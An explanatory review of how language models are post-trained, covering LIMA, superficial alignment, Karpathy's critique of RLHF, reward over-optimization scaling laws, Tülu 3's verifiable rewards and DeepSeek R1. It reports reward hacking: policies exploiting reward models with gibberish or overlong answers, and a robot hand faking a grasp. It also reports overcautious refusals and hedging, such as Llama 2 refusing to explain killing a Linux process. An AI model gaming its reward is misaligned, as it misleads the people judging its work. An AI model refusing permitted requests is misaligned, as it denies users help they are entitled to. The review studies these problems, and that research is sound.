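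"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter Llama model on 1,000 prompts and answers. Of these, 750 came from online forums and how-to guides, and the researchers wrote most of the other 250. On 300 test prompts, people judged the resulting model, LIMA, as good as or better than DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, 65% of the time, and as good as or better than GPT-4 43% of the time. Adding 30 sample conversations to the training data raised the share of excellent replies in longer chats from 45% to 76%. In separate tests on a smaller model, training on up to 16 times as many examples of the same kind did not improve the results, but training on better and more varied examples did.

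These figures count ties in LIMA's favour, and DaVinci003 started from a different pretrained model, so the comparison is partly between two pretraining runs. Zhou and colleagues did not test whether adding RLHF to LIMA would help. They reported that an unlucky sample or an adversarial prompt could often lead to a weak answer. LIMA answered 80% of 30 sensitive prompts safely, including six of the ten with malicious intent. So RL is unnecessary for teaching a model to answer like an assistant, but LIMA is poor evidence that RL adds nothing to reliability or safety. Lambert recalls many early papers that approximated RLHF with limited supervised tuning, and reports that later work repeatedly found RLHF hard to do without.

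### Which words the tuned model changes

*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) examined, token by token, how tuning changes a model's output. A tuned model answered 1,000 prompts, always choosing its most likely next token. At each position, the researchers gave the pretrained model the prompt and the tuned model's text so far, and checked where the pretrained model ranked the tuned model's choice. They called a position shifted if the chosen token ranked fourth or lower.

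Llama 2 and its chat version, which Meta trained with RLHF, had the same first choice of token at 77.7% of positions, and the chat model's first choice was among the pretrained model's top three at 92.2%. Lin and colleagues reported that 5% to 7% of tokens were shifted, meaning outside the top three, across three pairs of models, though the 92.2% figure implies nearly 8% for this pair. The shifted tokens were mostly words that set the tone or structure of an answer, such as "Thank", "However" and "Here", or words used in refusals and warnings, such as "cannot" and "sorry". Facts usually appeared at unshifted positions. In one example, the answer to a user's question was a Chihuahua, and the pretrained model also ranked that word first. The differences were largest in the first few tokens and shrank as the answer went on.

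If tuning mostly changes the opening and style of a response, a prompt might have the same effect. Lin and colleagues gave pretrained models a fixed prompt of about 1,000 tokens, containing general instructions and three sample answers in the style of ChatGPT. GPT-4 and ChatGPT judged the responses on a five-point scale. The untuned 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 scored 3.33 with a bare template and 4.74 with this prompt, while the RLHF-trained version scored 4.67. At 7 billion parameters, the RLHF version scored 4.47 and the untuned model with the prompt scored 4.33.

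For the prompts tested, this is direct evidence that tuning mainly changed style and refusals. But even for those prompts, a small share of shifted tokens can matter a great deal. The pretrained model was given the tuned model's own text at every position, so it only had to continue an answer that had already started in the right way. Once that text includes "sorry", a refusal follows naturally, and the user gets a different answer even if few words changed.

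The counts also understate how far apart the two models are. A shifted token ranks fourth or lower in the pretrained model's predictions, so its probability is at most one in four. If 6% of the tokens in a 200-token answer are shifted, that makes 12 tokens, and the pretrained model would write that exact answer at most once in about 17 million attempts. Much of this improbability concerns wording, since the model might often make the same points in other words, but the share of shifted tokens doesn't show whether the wording or the substance changed.

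The study can't isolate the effect of RL either, because two of the three tuned models had only supervised fine-tuning and the third had RL as well. The prompts were mostly everyday requests, and Lin and colleagues warn that tuning may still be necessary for coding, mathematics and tasks in which a model acts over several steps. In a long calculation, one changed token can determine whether the result is right.

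*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) argues that such studies show only that superficial methods work to a certain degree, without measuring how much of the effect of tuning is superficial. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) finds the hypothesis too vague, because its supporters have left terms such as "knowledge" and "capabilities" undefined. They have also relied on different kinds of evidence: that tuning takes few examples, that it changes few parameters, or that a prompt can replace it. A skill could pass one of these tests and fail another, for instance if it takes only a few examples to teach but requires changes throughout the network. The 2026 paper proposes a stricter definition based on algorithmic information theory, which measures complexity by the length of the shortest program that does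 a job.

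## August 2024: the claim that RLHF is barely reinforcement learning

Andrej Karpathy's August 2024 post, *RLHF is just barely RL*, is mainly about the reward, whereas the experiments on PPO and on superficial alignment examined the learning method and the starting model. Karpathy had left OpenAI earlier that year and started a company for AI in education, according to The Decoder's *AI researcher says that ChatGPT's "secret ingredient" may be holding back LLM*. In the post, which he calls a rant, he argues that RL is powerful and RLHF is not, mainly through a comparison with AlphaGo.

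### AlphaGo trained on people's impressions

AlphaGo learned by playing games of Go and adjusting itself to win more of them. Karpathy imagines how developers would have trained it with RLHF. They would show people two board positions at a time and ask which they liked better. After collecting perhaps 100,000 comparisons, they would train a reward model to agree with the average judgement, which he calls a "vibe check". RL would then teach the program to make moves that lead to positions the reward model likes. Karpathy thinks this would have led nowhere interesting, for two reasons:

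1. People may like a position that does not lead to a win.
2. Some positions are unlike any that people compared, and the reward model gives a few of these very high scores by chance. RL would quickly find them.

He sees both problems in language models and considers the second much worse. The first is that people reward answers that look good but may not solve the task. The second is that a language model trained for too long starts to give nonsensical answers that the reward model rates as excellent, such as the word "the" repeated over and over. Developers can add these answers to the reward model's training data, but the language model will find others, so they have to stop training after a few hundred or a few thousand steps.

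Karpathy still thinks that RLHF makes assistants better, mainly because judging is easier than writing. Most people could pick the best of several poems about paperclips, even though few could write a good one. He adds that a reward model good enough to detect invented facts can train the policy to avoid them.

Stiennon and colleagues' work on summaries supports Karpathy on the value of human judgements, since a model trained on comparisons beat a much larger one trained by imitation. But it also weakens his Go example, because if people can recognize better work than they can produce, a program trained on their judgements may surpass them at the task. The 2017 experiments on games and robots also suggest that a learned reward can sometimes be enough. The Hopper robot learned its backflip from one, and on Enduro the policy trained on human comparisons beat ordinary RL.

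Go would be harder to judge than either of these, because someone comparing two Go positions has to estimate who will win many moves later. The judges of the 2017 clips could ignore long-term consequences. Karpathy's pessimism is therefore better justified for Go than for learned rewards in general.

### A complaint about the reward

Karpathy's argument does not depend on the number of steps in the task, and he never objects that a chatbot writes one answer and stops. In his hypothetical, AlphaGo still plays whole games against an opponent who responds to its moves, and only the source of the reward changes. He mentions the environment once, when he describes Go as a closed game with constrained dynamics and a reward that is easy to compute and impossible to game.

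His standard and Sutton and Barto's therefore classify some cases in opposite ways. The backflip is a full RL problem by their definition but barely RL by Karpathy's, because its reward was learned. One-step training on arithmetic is only a contextual bandit by the textbook definition, but Karpathy's objection does not apply to it. AlphaGo meets both standards and InstructGPT meets neither, so comparing them cannot show which difference matters.

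### How far a policy can go before quality falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, had measured Karpathy's second problem almost two years before his post. Because human judges would have been very expensive, the three OpenAI researchers used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model instead. They defined its score, which they called the gold reward, as the true quality of an answer.

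They used the gold model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one with the higher score as preferred. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these comparisons and kept the rest for testing. Then they optimized a language model with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using either PPO or best-of-n sampling, and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

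The gold score rose at first, reached a peak and then fell, while the proxy score went on rising. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to the gold score for each method. Let d be the square root of the policy's KL divergence from the starting model, and let R be the gain in gold score since the start:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

RL: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model. Roughly, α is the rate at which quality improves early on, and β is the strength of the effect that later lowers it. Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the peak is at d = α/(2β), and the gain falls to zero at twice that distance. For RL, the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1), where the gain is βd, and it falls to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. Beyond that point, the model is worse than before training.

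Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results with up to 1,000 attempts per prompt, then checked its predictions with up to 60,000. The RL formula can't be right very close to the start of training, where its slope is infinite, but they found that the alternatives fitted worse.

The size of the reward model had a large effect. For RL, one value of α fitted reward models of every size, while β fell smoothly as the reward models grew larger. With invented values of 1 for α and 0.5 for β, quality peaks at a KL divergence of 7.4 nats, with a gain of 1.36. If a larger reward model lowers β to 0.4, the peak moves to 20 nats and the gain rises to 1.79.

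Karpathy is therefore right that developers have to stop training, but the stopping point depends on the reward model. Without a KL penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps. In the invented example, developers could train for about 65% more steps with the larger reward model.

More data also helped, though with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were hardly better than chance. Training four times on the same data did not improve the gold score, while training once on four times as much data improved it substantially.

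Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their peak gold scores at almost the same divergence, so the larger policy did not exploit the reward model sooner. Gao and colleagues tested only these two sizes, and they warn that the formulas may fail for models capable enough to manipulate a reward model deliberately.

### Random errors and unfamiliar answers

Gao and colleagues also explain why the two problems in Karpathy's post have different effects. Suppose that the proxy score is the true quality plus independent random noise, and that both follow bell curves. If an answer scores x points above average on the proxy, its expected true quality is above average by

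x × (variance of quality) / (variance of quality + variance of noise)

If the variances are equal, half of the apparent improvement is real. True quality still rises whenever the proxy score rises, so this kind of noise makes optimization less productive but can't make answers worse.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the comparisons. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may learn to reward length itself, and the policy will then write answers far longer than anyone wants. OpenAI researchers had seen this happen in other experiments with the InstructGPT setup. The analysis supports Karpathy's view that the second problem is worse, at least when the errors in people's judgements are random.

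Human judges can also make systematic errors, which the experiment leaves out because the gold model replaces the judges. Gao and colleagues call this its main limitation. Their example is a simulated robot hand, trained on human feedback, that learned to look as if it were grasping a ball. It would have learned to do this even with a perfect model of those judges.

Over-optimization also happens without RL. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applies the formula for over-optimization in RL to DPO and similar methods, which train no separate reward model. GPT-4 judged the quality of the answers, and the formula fitted the results well, with about half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length did not remove the problem and may have made it worse. Developers who drop the RL stage therefore still have to decide when to stop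 optimizing.

### Fresh comparisons and more comparisons

Karpathy expects a repaired reward model to fail again in a new place. Gao and colleagues worked out what their RL formula implies if developers collect fresh comparisons and retrain the reward model between rounds. When k rounds each cover an equal share of the distance, the gain is

R(d) = d(α − β ln d + β ln k)

The peak is then k times as far from the starting model and k times as high. Each round still has its own stopping point, as Karpathy would predict, but the gains add up. This result comes from a calculation, not an experiment. It assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round and that the distances add up, and Gao and colleagues expect it to fail beyond some number of rounds. In earlier experiments by Ziegler and colleagues, refreshing the reward model helped on summaries but not on style.

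Collecting more comparisons in a single round brings smaller returns. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The peak gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

Their theory also gives an upper limit on the gain. If σ is the standard deviation of answer quality, M the number of comparisons, and p the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt, the gain can't exceed

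σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM))

With p set to 1, its most generous value, Karpathy's 100,000 comparisons allow a gain of at most 4.9 standard deviations. A million comparisons would raise the limit only to 5.4.

The theory treats the quality of each answer as independent of every other, so comparing some answers gives no information about the rest. Real reward models do generalize, and the experiments tested them on new prompts. The square-root-logarithm curve fitted those results far better than a straight line did. For the smallest proxy, though, it was barely distinguishable from a plain logarithm, and with noisy labels the plain logarithm fitted slightly better. Aouad and colleagues used no human judges. They selected or reweighted answers that a fixed model had already written instead of training a policy, so the slow growth describes the gains from applying a learned reward to that model's answers.

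### Objective mismatch

A reward model can fail its users even if the policy never produces gibberish. Lambert and Calandra (2023), in *The Alignment Ceiling*, call this objective mismatch, a term from model-based RL, where a program learns a model of how its surroundings will respond and uses the model's predictions to choose actions. The model is trained to predict accurately, but the most accurate model does not necessarily lead to the best actions.

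Lambert and Calandra argue that RLHF has three loosely connected parts: the reward model, the policy, and the tests that developers use to judge the result. Success in one part does not guarantee success in the next, although developers commonly assume that a rising reward score means a better model. Reward models often agree with no more than 60% to 75% of held-out comparisons, and the people who supplied the comparisons may not want the same things as the chatbot's users.

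*The Alignment Ceiling* gives the example of Llama 2's chat model, which refused to answer "How do I kill a Linux process" because it confused stopping a program with killing a living thing. It also mentions ChatGPT's hedging, wordiness and self-doubt. The paper suggests that reward models may overvalue phrases that do not help the user, such as safety warnings, and that the RL stage exploits this. It is a position paper, so these examples illustrate the diagnosis but do not test it.

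The diagnosis overlaps with Karpathy's first complaint, but the remedies differ. Karpathy wants to replace the vibe check with an actual reward. Lambert and Calandra want developers to study how the three parts fit together, and to build reward models and tests that match the intended use. An exact reward would not remove the mismatch by itself, because a model trained only on arithmetic, with a perfect reward, might still be a poor assistant.

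### Whether the name still fits

Before Karpathy's post, Lambert and Calandra had described RLHF as a version of RL applied to language. They classified the task as a contextual bandit because the model takes no further action on a prompt after answering, and they noted that it lacks the usual kind of RL environment. Ahmadian and colleagues had taken the same view of the task, and neither group thought that having only one step kept it from being RL.

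A contributor to *Don't you think RLHF solves outer alignment*, a LessWrong forum discussion, goes further and calls RLHF "just a fancy word for reinforcement learning". The discussion was about outer alignment, the AI safety problem of giving a system an objective that matches what its designers want. The contributor sees no principled difference between RLHF and other RL, and notes that RL was the standard example of this problem long before chatbots. On this view, a reward that fails to capture what people want is a familiar problem in RL.

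The wider definition counts more against Karpathy's title than against his argument, because he can accept it and still maintain that RL against a learned reward has less potential than RL against the result of a game. Gao and colleagues' curves support that claim for a fixed reward model, because the gain peaks and then falls, whereas a program that trains on winning can't raise its score without winning more.

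### Actual rewards for open-ended tasks

Karpathy ends by claiming that nobody had convincingly demonstrated production-grade "actual" RL on a language model in an open domain and at scale. He blames the difficulty of finding a reward, and asks how anyone could objectively score a summary, a joke, an answer to a vague question about a failed software installation, or a translation of Java code into Python. He thinks the problem is solvable in principle, and that a language model trained this way would have a real chance of beating people at open-ended problem solving. He later became sceptical of RL for language models more generally, according to The Decoder's *AI researcher Andrej Karpathy says he's bearish on reinforcement learning for LLM*.

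Researchers had already trained language models on exact rewards in narrower settings when Karpathy made his claim. A few months earlier, Xu and colleagues had trained code models on test results. Lambert and Calandra cite several projects from 2023 that used unit tests or successful execution as feedback on code. These were research projects on one kind of task, so they don't contradict Karpathy's qualified claim.

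His four examples also differ in how easily the results can be checked. A developer can check a translation from Java to Python by running both programs on the same inputs and comparing the outputs. A training system can check a suggested fix for an installation problem if it can try the fix on a real machine. A joke has no such test, and a summary has only partial ones, such as whether its facts appear in the source. For those tasks, the reward still has to come from a person's judgement or a model of it.

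## Late 2024 to 2025: rewards that can be checked and long chains of reasoning

OpenAI announced o1 on 12 September 2024, about a month after Karpathy wrote that nobody had convincingly demonstrated "actual" RL on a language model at scale. OpenAI had used RL to train o1 to write a long chain of thought before it answers. Users see only a summary of this reasoning. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) gives results on the AIME, a fifteen-problem exam for the strongest US high-school mathematicians. GPT-4o, an earlier model, solved 12% of the 2024 problems on average, while o1 solved 74% with one attempt at each. Taking the most common answer from 64 attempts raised o1's score to 83%, and using a learned scoring function to choose among 1,000 attempts raised it to 93%.

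According to OpenAI, o1 learned to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into easier ones, and try another approach when the first one failed. Its accuracy rose steadily with more RL and with more time to think. OpenAI did not describe the reward, so the results could not show whether an exact reward was responsible.

### Tülu 3 and the name RLVR

Two months later, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit in Seattle, published the full recipe for its Tülu 3 models. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) called the last stage of training reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. This stage kept the objective of RLHF, including the KL penalty, but replaced the reward model with a check that gives 10 if the answer passes and 0 if it fails. About half of the 30,000 prompts were maths problems with known answers. The rest contained instructions that a program could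 check the answer against, such as a minimum number of words. The stage used PPO and started from a model already trained with supervised fine-tuning and DPO. Earlier projects had trained models this way on mathematics alone, and Xu and colleagues had done so on code, but Tülu 3 made it a routine stage in training a general assistant.

The gains were small and mostly limited to the skills that the checks covered. The 8-billion-parameter model improved from 84.3% to 87.6% on grade-school word problems and from 42.0% to 43.7% on competition mathematics. Its average over all the tests rose only from 64.4 to 64.8, and its safety score fell from 87.2 to 85.5. The 405-billion-parameter model improved from 59.9% to 67.3% on competition mathematics, but almost half of that gain made up for a drop from 63.4% during the DPO stage just before.

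Lambert and colleagues also tried adding a reward model's scores to the check, which made the results noisier and lowered the score on word problems. Even with the check alone, they saw over-optimization: when they weakened the KL penalty, the policy moved further from the starting model and its average score across all the tests usually fell. A program can check arithmetic exactly, but a policy can keep earning that reward while getting worse at an assistant's other tasks. Lambert and Calandra had described this kind of mismatch a year earlier.

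### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that scored about as well as o1 on the AIME. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a version of which later appeared in *Nature*, describes R1 and an experimental model called R1-Zero. R1-Zero shows the effect of checkable rewards more clearly because DeepSeek trained it with RL directly after pretraining. The team suspected that human examples of reasoning would limit the approaches the model tried.

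The starting model was DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for any one token. DeepSeek had pretrained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Each training step went as follows:

1. The program put each of 32 questions into a fixed template, which told the model to write its reasoning first and then its answer, each between its own markers. The template gave no advice on how to reason.
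2. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, 512 in all.
3. A set of rules scored every answer. The accuracy reward for a maths problem was 1 if the final answer matched the reference and 0 otherwise. For programming tasks, the system ran the code on test cases. A format reward, with equal weight, encouraged the model to put its reasoning between the markers.
4. The program compared the 16 scores for each question and adjusted the model to make the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely.

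DeepSeek repeated this for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million answers. Its reasoning questions included 26,000 in mathematics, 17,000 in competitive programming, 22,000 multiple-choice questions in science and 15,000 logic puzzles. The team left out mathematical proofs because they are hard to check.

The comparison in the last step is GRPO, which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), six months before Karpathy's post. GRPO sets an answer's credit to its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. In *DeepSeekMath*, it raised a small model's scores on four maths tests by 4 to 6 points.

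Suppose all 16 answers follow the format and 4 are correct. The format reward is the same for every answer, so it drops out. The average accuracy reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct answer gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. If only one answer is correct, it gets +3.87 and the others get −0.26, so a correct answer has a stronger effect when it is rare.

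If the 16 answers are all wrong or all right, every credit is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. A model that solves a question once in 100 attempts has only a 15% chance of getting at least one correct answer in 16. Lambert reports in *Lecture 5* of his post-training course that many developers therefore test their questions beforehand and keep those the model solves roughly 20% to 80% of the time. He adds that, according to several sources, this kind of training became workable only with pretrained models from about 2024 onwards.

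DeepSeek kept a weak KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.001, and made the current policy the new reference every 400 steps. The team updated the reference because a policy can move far from its first reference over thousands of steps, and they wanted to leave room for exploration while keeping training stable. Xu and colleagues had also let the reference follow the policy. Over many rounds, this stops the penalty from limiting how far the policy moves from the starting model.

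Before RL, the model solved 15.6% of the AIME 2024 problems on average in a single attempt. Afterwards it solved 77.9%, or 86.7% when its most common answer across several attempts was used. On the hardest level of another maths problem set, accuracy rose from about 55% to 90%. Leaked test questions probably don't explain most of the rise, because the RL questions came from competitions held before 2023 and the same pretrained model had done poorly before RL. Guo and colleagues concede that their filters could have missed paraphrased test questions in the pretraining data.

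The answers also grew longer, into the thousands of tokens, although length was not part of the reward. Longer answers leave room for checking. Suppose, for illustration, that a solution takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right 95% of the time. It then reaches the correct answer 36% of the time. If it rereads each step and repairs four out of five errors, it succeeds 82% of the time. Use of words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" rose five- to sevenfold during training. Guo and colleagues call one such passage an "aha moment", in which the model interrupts its work on an equation to re-evaluate it. The printed passage ends while the model is repeating its first steps, so it doesn't show whether the re-evaluation helped.

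Guo and colleagues attribute the growth in response length solely to the model's own adaptation. But at step 8,200 they raised the maximum length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both length and accuracy jumped. The word "wait", nearly absent early on, also became common after about step 8,000. Some of the apparent leap may therefore come from the higher limit.

They also credit the pretraining data, which contained a great deal of mathematics and code, with enabling the model to write plausible solutions for RL to select from. Experiments over the next year and a half tested whether RL did more than select.

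### Where preference tuning stayed

Guo and colleagues did not use a learned reward model for reasoning because they had seen policies exploit such models during large-scale RL. Retraining the reward model to keep up with the policy would also have taken a lot of computation and complicated the process. In one of their runs against a reward model for helpfulness, the reward kept rising while the policy's results on competitive programming problems fell. Gao and colleagues had measured this kind of over-optimization, but here the policy got worse at a skill that the reward model was not meant to judge.

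R1-Zero was not a good assistant. It mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, which was hard to read, and it won only 24.7% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general requests with a language model as judge. To make R1, DeepSeek went back to the pretrained model and added four stages:

1. Supervised fine-tuning on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, which people and language models had rewritten from R1-Zero's output.
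2. RL with rule-based rewards, plus a reward for keeping to one language.
3. Supervised fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples. Some 600,000 were reasoning examples, mostly correct solutions by the model from the second stage, and the rest covered tasks such as writing and translation.
4. RL for 1,700 steps on a mixture of rewards, with preference-based rewards only in the last 400 steps.

The preferences in the fourth stage came from DeepSeek-V3, the company's existing assistant, which judged each pair of answers four times. DeepSeek trained the reward model for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs with a clear winner, and a second reward model on 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe. The helpfulness model scored only the final answer, to avoid interfering with the reasoning. OpenAI also kept preferences out of o1's chain of thought, but it did so to keep an unaltered record that it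 could check for signs of the model manipulating users.

The fourth stage raised R1's AlpacaEval win rate from 62.1% to 87.6%, while its AIME score rose only from 78.1% to 79.8%. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated to cover R1, attributes the late introduction of preferences to the need to establish the model's reasoning first. Guo and colleagues limited training on the preference signal to 400 steps because more might lead to reward hacking.

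### The comparison with RLHF

The five criteria that came from the older RL literature separate RLHF from R1-Zero's training on some points but not on others.

| Criterion | InstructGPT's RL stage | R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from evaluated trials | Yes | Yes |
| Actions that change later situations | Only by adding to the model's own text | Only by adding to the model's own text |
| Reward outside the learner's control | A frozen reward model with errors to exploit | Answer matching, tests and format rules |
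| Exploration beyond the starting behaviour | A KL penalty tied to the starting model | A weak KL penalty with a moving reference |
| Learning that continues in use | No | No |

The main change is in the quality of the reward, which determines how long training remains useful. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps on checked answers but limited R1's training with preference rewards to 400 steps. According to Lambert, developers who train on single-answer maths problems usually drop the KL penalty because checkable rewards are harder to over-optimize. Open-Reasoner-Zero, an open replication of R1-Zero's approach, used PPO without the penalty.

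A check can still reward bad reasoning. DeepSeek's science questions offered four to eight options, so a guess was right between one time in eight and one time in four, and a lucky guess earned the same accuracy reward as a sound argument. The chess program in Sutton and Barto's warning could similarly earn its reward without doing what the designers wanted. Checking a number or running a test makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

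R1-Zero meets Karpathy's main demand for a reward that a policy can't raise just by finding answers that look good, but not his wider challenge of finding an objective reward for open-ended work. DeepSeek still relied on reward models for writing and general questions, and Guo and colleagues describe scaling up RL on such tasks as an open problem. Lambert notes that developers now commonly mix checks with other rewards, including written grading criteria, so a clean division between RLHF and RLVR is useful for teaching but rare in practice.

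### Thousands of tokens and one decision

R1-Zero's attempts could be up to 65,536 tokens long, more than a thousand times the longest summary that Stiennon and colleagues allowed. But nothing outside the model responded until it had finished writing. R1 could not use a calculator or a search engine, and the checking program returned its score at the end. The horizon was therefore one, as in RLHF, if it is counted in decisions that the environment can respond to.

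*The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025), a survey led from Oxford, classifies this training in the same way, as a "degenerate" MDP with horizon T = 1, whether a rule-based check or a neural reward model computes the reward. It calls the whole class preference-based fine-tuning. That name suits RLHF better than training on arithmetic, but the classification depends on the structure of the task, not the source of the reward.

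*Beyond Pipelines* (Sang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) divides the field differently. It lists GRPO among the methods developed for long tasks, and argues that PPO and RLHF are unsuitable for such tasks because they depend on dense, step-by-step supervision. But RLHF usually gives one score per answer, as R1-Zero's training does. In DeepSeek's own comparison on maths problems, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO when PPO's λ was 0.95 but came close when it was 1, the setting that had worked best for Ahmadian and colleagues on dialogue. Using GRPO therefore does not make a task long in the sense that matters here.

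Backtracking makes the classification less obvious. Suppose a model solves an equation, substitutes the result into the original equation, gets a mismatch, and tries another method. What it writes at token 3,000 depends on the result of the check at token 2,000, which it had not worked out when it began. Sutton and Barto count mental acts as actions, so in the token-level description this is sequential decision making.

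Long chains of reasoning also make credit assignment harder. An estimator like PPO's has to predict the final score from a partial answer, which Guo and colleagues point out is less feasible when the model may later revise or contradict what it has written. GRPO avoids the estimator but gives every token of an answer the same credit. If a correct answer contains a false start, training therefore reinforces the false start as much as the steps that corrected it.

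But the model receives no new information when it backtracks. The equation already determines whether the first method works, and a more capable model might have seen the answer immediately. A Pong player, however, cannot work out by thinking where an unpredictable opponent will send the ball. Backtracking within an answer is like calculating variations in chess before choosing a move. If the model checks its work incorrectly, nothing in the rollout will expose the error, and the only effect will be a lower score at the end.

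Backtracking therefore involves sequential computation but no sequential interaction with the world. Training on it helps so much in mathematics because it gives a model practice at catching errors that further thought can reveal, but it doesn't teach the model to respond to events it could not have predicted.

### RL's share of training compute

InstructGPT's RL stage took less than 2% as much computation as pretraining GPT-3. For later models, the published figures are mostly amounts of RL computation, not shares of the total. Training R1-Zero took 512 GPUs about 198 hours, or 101,000 GPU hours. Training R1 took another 41,000 GPU hours, and producing its supervised data took 5,000. Guo and colleagues put the cost of all three at $294,000, assuming GPUs rent for $2 an hour. Ai2's RLVR stage for the largest Tülu 3 model took 256 GPUs 46 hours, or about 11,800 GPU hours.

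If every one of R1-Zero's 5.3 million answers had reached the maximum length, the model would have written about 210 billion tokens, or 1.4% of the 14.8 trillion in its pretraining data. Most answers were far shorter, so the real number was much lower. The percentage of tokens is not the percentage of computation, because a token that the model generates, scores and learns from usually takes more computation than one it processes once in pretraining.

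Most of the computation in RL goes to generating answers. For Olmo 3, another Ai2 model, Lambert reports that generating answers took 5 to 14 times as much computation as learning from them, and that the GPUs assigned to learning were idle about 75% of the time. Estimates of RL's share therefore depend heavily on whether they include generation.

In 2016 Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, compared machine learning to a cake, with learning from unlabelled data as the bulk of the cake, supervised learning as the icing and RL as the cherry. Lambert thinks RL's share of computation may now be larger than the cherry, now that developers train models to act as agents. He gives no figure, and lists the balance between pretraining and RL over the next one to ten years as an open question.

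## 2025 to 2026: whether checkable rewards teach anything the starting model lacked

R1-Zero's jump in accuracy on the AIME could have come from reweighting rather than a new ability, if the pretrained model already found the right answers on some attempts and training made those attempts common. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by letting models that had not undergone RLVR try each problem many times. They concluded that RLVR had taught the models no fundamentally new reasoning, which started a dispute that continued through 2026.

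### Solving a problem at least once

Coverage at k attempts, which researchers usually write as pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k tries. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each try, the chance that it succeeds at least once is

1 − (1 − p)^k

The ranking of two models can reverse as k grows. In an invented example, half the problems on a test are easier and half are harder. The starting model solves an easier problem 20% of the time and a harder one 2% of the time. The trained model solves an easier problem 80% of the time and a harder one 0.5% of the time.

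| Attempts per problem | Coverage of the starting model | Coverage of the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.0% | 40.3% |
| 8 | 49.1% | 52.0% |
| 16 | 62.4% | 53.9% |
| 128 | 96.2% | 73.7% |
| 1,024 | 100.0% | 99.7% |

The trained model solves more problems than the starting model when each gets up to nine attempts per problem, but the starting model solves more from the tenth attempt on. By 1,024 attempts the gap has almost closed, because neither model has a success rate of exactly zero on any problem. Coverage at k attempts, the share of problems solved at least once in k tries, mostly depends on how many problems a model solves at a rate above about 1/k.

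Yue and colleagues compared starting models with their RLVR-trained versions on mathematics, code and problems that include images. For mathematics they used versions of Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (7, 14 and 32 billion) that other researchers had trained with GRPO, plus two models known for strong AIME results. They gave the starting and trained models the same prompt, without worked examples, and allowed up to 128 attempts at each problem on most tests and up to 1,024 on competition exams.

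On every mathematics test, the trained models scored higher with only a few attempts per problem, but the starting models caught up and overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, the 32-billion-parameter starting model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. On the 2024 AIME, a trained model that began nearly 30 points ahead still lost its lead. The pattern was the same on code and image problems.

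The starting model's advantage was often small, though, and sometimes absent. When Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with six different RL algorithms, coverage at 256 attempts on held-out competition problems was between 67.0% and 69.7%, against 69.1% for the starting model. On the easier MATH500 test, all six trained models finished slightly ahead, but every model scored above 96%, which left little room for differences. Longer training lowered coverage. After 450 steps of GRPO, first-attempt accuracy on the training problems had risen from 9.9% to 42.5%, while coverage at 256 attempts had fallen from 67.2% to 64.3%.

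### Whether the solutions were already there

Yue and colleagues compared which problems each model solved. On the 2024 AIME, the starting model solved 23 of the 30 problems and the trained model solved 19, all of which the starting model had also solved. In a range of about 50 coding problems, the trained model solved 20, only one of which the starting model had not solved.

They also asked whether the starting model could have written the trained model's answers. For this they used perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text. For an answer of T tokens it is

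exp(−(1/T) Σ ln π₀(y_t | s_t))

where π₀(y_t | s_t) is the probability that the starting model gives to token t after the text before it. A perplexity of 1 means that the model was certain of every token, and a perplexity of 2 means that each token was, on average, as uncertain as a coin toss. Yue and colleagues took 16 answers from each model to each of two AIME problems. The starting model predicted the trained model's answers about as well as the most predictable of its own, and the team concluded that RLVR draws on reasoning that the starting model already contains.

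This evidence is thin, partly because it comes from two problems and partly because perplexity is an average. Suppose a 1,000-token answer contains ten decisive tokens, each with a probability of one in 100 under the starting model, where the tokens in an ordinary answer would have a probability close to one. The ten tokens make the answer 10²⁰ times less likely but raise its perplexity by less than 5%. An answer's perplexity can therefore look typical of the starting model even when the answer depends on a few tokens that the model would almost never produce together.

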